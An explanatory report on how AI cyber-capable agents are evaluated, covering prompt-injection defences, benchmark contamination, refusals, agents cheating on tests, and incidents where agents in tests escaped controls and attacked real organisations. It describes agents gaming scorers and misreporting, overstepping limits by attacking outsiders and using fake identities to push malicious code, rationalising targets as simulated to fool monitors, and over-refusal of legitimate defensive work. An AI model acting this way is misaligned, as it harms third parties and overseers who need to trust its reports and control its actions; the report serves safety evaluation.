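Since no model resists every injection, most published safeguards work outside the model. Some have been measured on general-purpose agents, but there is much less evidence for agents that attack systems. In *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) reviewed 20 such agents and listed the risk of running an unsafe command as a gap in every one. They rated the agents from published designs, not experiments. They call for standard benchmarks, better control over tools and better audit records.

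OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS, 2026) turns many of the proposed safeguards into requirements, including keeping instructions separate from what the target sends, enforcing a list of permitted actions outside the model, and keeping a tamper-evident log. According to its overview, the standard has 173 requirements in three tiers. OWASP has no certification body and lets suppliers assess themselves, so a supplier's claim to meet the standard is not independent evidence that its agent is hard to fool.

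#### Separating the target's data from instructions

The simplest defense is to tell the model not to trust the target. All the ATOBench agents received this instruction, so the study cannot show whether it helped, but it clearly did not protect the SQL injection findings.

A stricter design uses two agents. One reads untrusted material but cannot act on it, and the other acts but never sees the original text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested this design on 649 email attacks that had all worked against a single agent. With two agents, 0.31% still succeeded. When a single agent received the material in a fixed data format that strips out persuasive wording, 14.18% succeeded, and with both protections none did.

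These effects are large, but the researchers had chosen attacks that beat the old design, and nobody rewrote them to beat the new one. Separation also does little about false evidence. If the target falsely reports that a login failed, the reading agent will pass that on in its neutral summary.

#### Limiting what the agent may do

A program outside the model can check each action against fixed rules, so even a hijacked agent can't do anything the rules forbid. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a system of this kind, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent reduced the average success rate of injection attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to get around Progent did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%.

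That is encouraging, but the researchers used one small, weak model and one attack template, and they present the result as a single data point. They warn that developers have mostly tested such systems on fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences looked strong in tests of this kind, and for most of them the reported rate of successful attacks was near zero. When other researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

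Limits can also make an agent somewhat less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL, a stricter system that tracks where each piece of data came from, completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as much text. The loss of usefulness could be greater for a testing agent, whose job involves actions that most rules would forbid. Rules about where it may connect are probably more practical than rules about what it may do there. They could stop a hijacked agent from attacking an outsider's machine, but not from being misled by a false reply.

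#### Confirming findings independently

Agents often check their own findings by writing a script that demonstrates the flaw. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 30 cases in which such scripts could be run on both the vulnerable software and a repaired version. The scripts reported success in 17 cases, but in 11 of them the same signal appeared on the repaired version, so it was not evidence of the flaw. The scripts also missed 4 of the 10 genuine signals. Some scripts caused a crash themselves to "simulate" the flaw.

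A larger search for flaws had the same problem. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a demonstration that the agent had run. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that many were false alarms despite the demonstrations. Some of the flaws could be exploited only in the test environment, which the agents had set up themselves.

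A better check is to compare the vulnerable software with a repaired copy, as BountyBench does. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) combines this comparison with a hidden verifier that checks for the actual effect of an attack, such as a change in stored data. The researchers confirm that the verifier does not trigger before the attack or on the repaired copy. AgentCyberRange's planted strings and marker files serve a similar purpose.

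When a target is deceptive, the source of the confirmation also matters. A second agent that sent the same request through the ATOBench proxy would receive the same false reply. Someone with access to the shop's server could see that the login had succeeded. A system's owner usually has that access, but an outside tester would have to ask for it.

#### Keeping the evidence out of the agent's reach

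An agent's account of its own work can be wrong, as Qwen3.7 Max's "verified" finding was. OWASP therefore requires a log that reveals whether it was later changed and, from the second tier up, storage that the agent cannot reach. These requirements are sensible, but they are still proposals and come without measurements of how many false findings they would catch.

ATOBench's proxy recorded both the shop's real reply and the version the agent saw, which let the researchers trace where each investigation went wrong. A log kept only on the tester's side would have held only the false reply. An owner has to compare the tester's log with the target's own records to detect this kind of deception.

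## Leaked answers, refusals and grading errors

A score can mislead even when the test's target is sound. The model may have seen the answers in training, its developer's safeguards may have stopped it from trying, or the scorer may have graded its work incorrectly. Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them, and they affect some models much more than others, so subtracting the same few points from every result would not correct for them.

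### Answers the model already knows

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. BOTS v1 may well be contaminated, because Splunk released it in 2017 and solutions have circulated since. Kassianik and colleagues gave six models the questions without logs, web search or other tools to see how much they could answer without investigating. In one version of this control, the models also received the official answers to earlier questions, as they do in the normal test.

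| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, with earlier answers | Full tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

When given only the question, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 50.5% of the points and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. With full tools, their scores were only three percentage points apart. Each model's gain, about 41 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 74 for Claude Fable 5, is not necessarily a measure of its skill.

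That calculation penalises a model for every answer it remembers, including those it could have found in the logs. Suppose two agents can each find all ten answers in a set of logs, and one has also memorised five. Both score ten with the logs, but subtracting the memorised answers would leave the agent that memorised them with five points and the other with ten, although they are equally good investigators.

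Dividing each model's gain by the points it still had available nearly closes the large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained 83% of those points, and Claude Fable 5, which gained 86%. This percentage doesn't measure true skill either, because it assumes that the questions a model remembers are as hard to investigate as the rest.

The scores without tools are also an imperfect measure of memory, because a model may work out some answers from general security knowledge, or remember an address only when a log entry prompts it. Kassianik and colleagues call the results consistent with contamination but do not claim to know how the models got their answers.

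The middle column is the closest comparison with the normal test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.2% there. When the researchers reran the model with full tools in late July, it scored 78.8%, only 1.6 points higher. But it had scored 91.4% in the first full run, and the researchers ran each control only once, so the benefit of the logs is uncertain. These results give an owner little information about how well the model would investigate an unfamiliar incident.

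Kassianik and colleagues recommend several further controls. The evaluator can ask the model for its answer before it searches anything, which identifies the questions it already knew. The evaluator can also alter the questions, for example by changing an attacker's address throughout the logs. If the model still gives the old address, its answer must have come from memory. The change must be made in every related record, or the evidence will be inconsistent.

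A model is less likely to have seen test questions that are kept private, so Irregular keeps the tasks in its *CyScenarioBench* private. But this means outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes. Questions can also become less private with use, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service sends the questions to that developer.

Testing a model on incidents that happened after its training ended avoids the problem of leaked answers, but only until developers train the next model. The new incidents may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them could mean either that the model had memorised the old answers or that the new tasks are harder.

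### A perfect score and a newer test

ExploitBench, an attack benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how hard it can be to separate those explanations. It measures how far an agent gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its 41 flaws come from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the developers' fix. The scorer checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice. It pools the results of five attempts at each flaw.

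In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several models on it. The best models reached the last step on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

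OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated the result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says contamination was the reason for building a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on that version, which covers June to August 2026.

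The 61-point drop does not measure contamination, because the tests differ in other ways. The new one includes attacks on official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow a complete attack, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Pooling attempts also raises the original score. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 40% chance of success on each would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time.

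Astra was not relying on memory alone, because during the new test it found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. The size of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. Sol scored 5.5%, but OpenAI attributes that to a 300-turn limit and gives 11.5% for a run at similar settings that hit fewer limits. Astra's score was seven times the first figure and about three times the second.

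The old version of ExploitBench is now saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. A model twice as capable as Astra would also score 100%. Even a private test with no contamination can become saturated if its tasks are too easy. OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests, CVE-Bench and an internal set of CTF challenges, because its models had saturated them.

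Claude Opus 4.8 also came close to the maximum score on BOTS v1, losing 500 of 10,300 points to wrong answers and about 133 to hints. A model with a perfect score would therefore beat it by only six percentage points, half as much as the GPT-5.6 models' scores fell between two runs in the same month. Harder tasks would leave some room to measure improvement. Evaluators can also compare time and cost, which still differed between the two Astra models on Zero Energy when both succeeded every time.

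### What refusals do to a score

Contamination tends to raise scores, and refusals tend to lower them. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures on Cybench, where each model made three attempts at 39 attack challenges. The fourth column of this table shows the scores recalculated without the refused attempts, and the last column shows the results of a later run.

| Model | Attempts refused | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals left out | Later run |
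|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 0% | No attempts left | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved the other 11. It therefore scores 9.4% if refusals are counted and 100% if they are excluded. The lower figure estimates how often the deployed model would solve these tasks on the account used for the test. It is far too low as a measure of capability, because it counts every refusal as a challenge the model could not solve.

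The higher figure is valid only if the 11 attempts were typical. They may not have been, since a model could refuse the tasks that look most like real attacks and accept the easier puzzles. This method gives no score for Claude Fable 5.

The number of refusals recorded also depends on the harness. It recorded a refusal when the provider blocked a reply, or when the model used no tool and wrote a phrase from a list of apologies, policy statements and expressions of inability. This method could in principle record a refusal when an agent was only admitting it was stuck. The harness also ended an attempt at the first refusal it detected, whereas a person might have reworded the request and carried on.

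OpenAI handles refusals differently in some of its biology tests, where it reports two scores. On one test, Astra scored 63.33% when refusals counted as wrong and 90.00% when they all counted as right. The model's ability on those questions should lie between the two. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench, the same method would give a range of 9.4% to 100%, so we can learn little about its skill from that run.

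Evaluators can narrow the range by testing a model with its safeguards off, as AISI and CAISI did with the US models in their July assessment. A refusal can also count in a model's favour. One part of UK AISI's *CyberSecEval 4* checks whether models help attackers, and its scorer automatically classifies refusals as safe behaviour.

### The runs after verification

Kassianik and colleagues made the later runs in the table after OpenAI verified their account. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% on Cybench but fell from 91.4% to 78.8% on BOTS v1.

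The researchers warn against attributing either change to verification alone. Looser safeguards are a plausible reason for the rise on Cybench, where refusals had caused all of the model's failures. They can't easily explain the fall on BOTS, because none of the three models had refused anything there in the first run. GPT-5.6 Luna also got worse on Cybench, from 79.5% to 72.6%. Isolating the effect of verification would require running a verified and an unverified account on the same tasks at the same time.

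### Refusals during a real incident

Refusals also affect people defending real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack material.

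Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. The company advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. In the same month, Claude Fable 5 had refusals in only 5 of 93 attempts on BOTS v1, so a defender who had looked only at that benchmark would not have expected so many. A question about an old intrusion is much less likely to trigger a safeguard than thousands of live attack commands, so a benchmark's refusal rate applies only to material like its own.

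The incident soon led to an argument about policy. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the safeguards had impaired defence and made US models less competitive. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders can't depend on tools that may refuse to examine malicious files during an attack. Hugging Face is built around open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

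The case is good evidence that safeguards can slow defenders down when they have little time to spare. It can't show whether the safeguards do more harm than good, because nobody knows how many attacks they prevent. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Before the incident, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. It covers 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all were for legitimate defence. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs.

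Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements and kept the tasks the same, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to distrust such claims. This could lead defending agents to refuse tasks, because their standing instructions often describe them as authorised security tools.

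The models in this study date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague advice as a refusal, so the percentages may not apply to current products. But developers still accept that their safeguards will sometimes hinder defenders. OpenAI says that Astra's default version will refuse to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, and that its safety checks may interrupt legitimate defensive work. It plans to give more defenders looser restrictions through its Daybreak programme. Defenders without that access can't count on the abilities that Astra showed on ExploitBench, because OpenAI ran that test without the usual safeguards.

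### Scorers that misread answers

Even when a model tries every task honestly, the scorer can get the result wrong. The simplest scorers compare text, such as Cybench's, which accepts any answer that contains the correct flag, regardless of capitalization. This works well because a flag is a distinctive string that hardly ever appears in an answer by accident.

The same rule is riskier for questions about logs. If the correct answer is "12" failed logins, a scorer that looks for those characters would also accept "112" and "either 12 or 15". If the reference answer is "21:36", the scorer would reject "9:36 pm". Requiring an exact match would fix the first two errors but reject more correct answers in unexpected formats. Telling the agent which format to use prevents many of these mistakes, and accepting a list of equivalent answers prevents others.

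Evaluators often use a language model to judge longer answers. The judge can recognise a correct finding in different words, but it can also accept a confident explanation that is wrong. Its errors affect weak and strong agents differently. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of failed answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. An agent that actually succeeds 20% of the time would score 27%, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 78%. The measured gap between them would be 51 points instead of 60.

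A judge also needs the right information. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, models that reviewed records of cyber tests struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded and often mistook ordinary solutions for improper ones. They became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Disagreements between reviewers helped staff find unclear rules.

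### Agents that take shortcuts

CAISI was looking for cheating, which it defines as solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. An agent can do this without intending to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, describe two kinds of cheating. The agent may find the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look, or it may satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

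Leaked answers differ from contamination in training because the agent obtains the answer during the test. Using a new model and a new benchmark doesn't prevent this if the solution is online or in a file the agent can open. CAISI found agents looking up published solutions to Cybench challenges. It had also accidentally left one challenge's answer in a configuration file, where agents found it.

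CAISI found a grading error in its own version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack a server through a specified flaw. For some tasks, the scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so several models got credit for overloading the server instead of using the flaw.

Cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of the Cybench runs and 4.8% of the CVE-Bench runs. On a hard test, where few runs succeed, 4.8% could be a large share of the successes. If agents succeeded in 20% of all runs, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of their successes. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same loopholes, so repairing a few tasks could change the scores noticeably.

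Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. In one comparison, every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. More recently, UK AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI checked five models, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

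Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people read the records of tests whose results it publishes, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results. This makes the scores more credible, though reviewers may have missed methods they didn't recognise.

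CAISI recommends a similar combination, with models searching the records and people checking what they flag. It also advises evaluators to keep agents away from the scoring files, remove leftover answers and add hidden checks. When an agent breaks a rule, the scorer should mark the attempt as a failure. Under CAISI's new CVE-Bench instructions, an attack counts only if it uses the specified flaw. By that rule, Astra would have failed the ExploitBench task in which it used a different flaw.

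Rules can also be too strict. CAISI used to tell agents not to look up any additional information about a flaw, but then decided to let them download the affected program's source code, as a human researcher would. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but it still lets agents in its cyber tests install software packages and visit approved sites, because security work often depends on outside tools and documentation.

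## Keeping cyber tests contained

Containment means keeping an agent's actions inside the systems that the evaluator set up for the test. Without it, an agent with internet access can look up answers and, more seriously, attack outsiders. Over two weeks in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents taking cyber tests had attacked real people or organisations. Containment also protects the score, because an agent that attacks somebody else's system has stopped doing the task.

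### What happens to the score

Suppose an agent makes 43 attempts at a simulated network. In nine, it targets a third party outside the test and fails to solve the task. It solves 20 of the other 34. Its success rate is 47% if the evaluator counts every attempt and 59% if they exclude those nine. As with refusals, neither figure reliably measures skill. The higher one probably overstates it, because an agent is more likely to go outside the test when it is stuck.

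OpenAI's records support that suspicion. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach.

Agents that get outside the test environment can also affect each other's results. In AISI's test, one agent left messages and accounts on a public site, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. Evaluators normally assume that repeated runs are independent, as in the calculation for the twelve runs on Zero Energy. If one run can help the next, repeated successes are weaker evidence of an agent's ability.

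### AISI's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models, from a comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions outside the scope of the test, 19 in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

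Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. If every run were independent, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But some Mythos 5 agents were building on what earlier ones had left behind, so the evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to this is weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

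No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, as it later did for Zero Energy. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends.

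Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the agents as they worked, and discovered the problem only when its general security system flagged unusual network traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

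### Breaches with other causes

OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them offline. An internal research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved to some extent. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its cyber tests, but within days agents had found another way to get online.

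Many agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, because they mistakenly believed the test also checked whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They had read that ExploitGym includes this check, but OpenAI's version did not. Stricter scoring rules, like the one CAISI adopted for CVE-Bench, stop an agent from getting credit for a shortcut, but they do not contain the agent, and in this case the belief that such a rule applied prolonged the attack.

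Anthropic's incidents began with an ordinary configuration mistake. An outside partner had built the test environment, and the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic first disclosed three incidents:

- Fifteen outside systems installed a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and the model got into a security vendor's database.
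- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

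| Test | Did the evaluator intend internet access? | Main cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Open access without stated limits, and some faulty prompts | Attempts to deceive and attack real people, with no known harm |
| OpenAI | No | Agents got round the controls | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic | No | A partner's mistake left the connection open | Break-ins at several organisations, including the deletion of records |

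In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) reviews the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures and warns against merging them into one story, because the environments, technical causes and consequences differed. Siddik concludes from both that the test environment is part of the security boundary.

The different causes call for different remedies. Testing the connection before the first run would have revealed Anthropic's problem, but AISI would have learned nothing new from such a test. It might not have helped OpenAI either, because OpenAI's controls blocked ordinary access and failed only when the agents attacked them.

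### Was the model mistaken or reckless?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

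AISI's researchers tested the same question on their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code and was working from a summary of everything it had done so far. They added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another language model simulated the replies to its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

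Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even when the summary contained all 16 statements. Yet with about four or more of them in the summary, it usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. When a section telling it not to attack was added, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An explicit limit therefore helps a great deal, but evaluators can't rely on it alone.

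Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also often continued in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their words and actions. Every model inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had nearly completed, so the experiment shows how readily a model abandons an attack, not how readily it starts one.

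Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached the conclusion that let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All 15 pointed towards a simulation, whereas a model that was just poor at weighing evidence would probably make some mistakes in the other direction too. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this habit because it helps to complete tasks, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect.

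Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in Anthropic's incident, recognising that the company was real but assuming that it was a permitted target. The model attacked significantly less often when Anthropic reran the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of Anthropic's four prompts clearly stated which systems were in scope, and such a statement might have been enough to stop the model.

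### Models that suspect a test

To find out how common this behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cyber challenges. Each run began with a record of failed attempts at the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tools' replies were fabricated.

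| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that the replies were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model may attack targets it classifies as fake more freely than real ones, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. They also argue that evaluators should take such behaviour seriously even when the model describes its situation as simulated, since Mythos 5 described a real person that way too.

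Tests can also err in the opposite direction, because a model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it much more often, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

Anthropic is more inclined to credit training. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Both explanations could be partly right, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations. Anthropic acknowledges a similar difficulty in its simulations, where its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

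The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In a simulation that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted scope, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time in the same simulation. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested, and that ranking is more informative than the percentages. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a model would attack an outsider during a real test.

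A rate of zero can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Claude Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further in a longer test.

### What AISI changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing.

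The first is tighter control of internet access, which is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests and which evaluators must now justify for each test. The second is live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. This might have shortened an incident that lasted three days, though its value depends on what the monitor looks at. Anthropic tested monitors that read an agent's reasoning after a run. They would have missed its Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. The alert that exposed AISI's incident came from network traffic, which shows where an agent is connecting regardless of what the agent believes.

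The third change is to design the tests more carefully, which includes checking that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way. This should make the scores more meaningful as well as improve safety, since failing an impossible task is not evidence of low skill. These checks are harder to apply to a benchmark like ExploitGym, where nobody may know whether a particular vulnerability can be exploited. For such tasks, evaluators could give the agent an accepted way to give up. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to stop among the causes of its breach, and the Claude Opus 4.6 incident also followed a failed attempt to stop.

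AISI describes these changes as only the first phase of its work, and it had not resumed all of its testing by October. It is still trying to make its simulations realistic enough to compare models that notice they are in a simulation, especially GPT-6 Astra. It has also given the research organisation METR access to the records of the July incident for an independent review.

Cutting off internet access does not fully contain a test, either. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. An agent that can do this has a good chance of recognising that it is being tested.

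### How much access a test needs

The main argument for open access is that real attackers have it. They download tools, read documentation and look up newly published flaws during an attack. A model tested without these may perform worse than it would in a criminal's hands, which could lead a government or developer relying on its score to underestimate the danger. AISI allowed access for this reason and says the practice was common among evaluators. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

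One argument against open access is that it can harm people outside the test, who never agreed to take part. UK AISI now holds, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Open access also makes scores harder to interpret. An agent may succeed by finding a published solution or using help left by an earlier agent, or fail because it spent its time on a stranger's project.

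Evaluators can provide much of the useful access without the open internet. They can copy the tools and documentation that a task needs into the closed network, or permit only approved sites, as CAISI does. This makes tests somewhat less realistic, mainly for attacks that depend on finding something unexpected online or deceiving people. Evaluators can test deception on simulated people or volunteers, since deceiving real strangers is not acceptable.

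Even a narrow connection needs testing, because OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service that only supplied them with software packages. Siddik recommends that evaluators list every tool, login and network path available to the agent, test those paths before the run, and decide in advance who can pause the test and who will notify anyone affected. These steps cost far less than building a range and don't make the agent's task less realistic. Telling the agent which systems it may attack also costs far less than building a range, and the task stays realistic because professional testers work within an agreed scope too.

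Tighter containment can make a test environment more artificial, so a model recognises it more easily and its behaviour there reveals less about what it would do elsewhere. This matters less when the test measures skill rather than behaviour, as long as the model still tries its best. A closed range made of real machines should be more convincing than AISI's replay, in which a language model made up every reply.

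Evaluators should be careful about telling an agent that everything it can reach is simulated. If containment fails, that statement becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as legitimate targets. Anthropic's prompts had described the environment as offline, so when Claude reached real websites, it could mistake them for part of the exercise.
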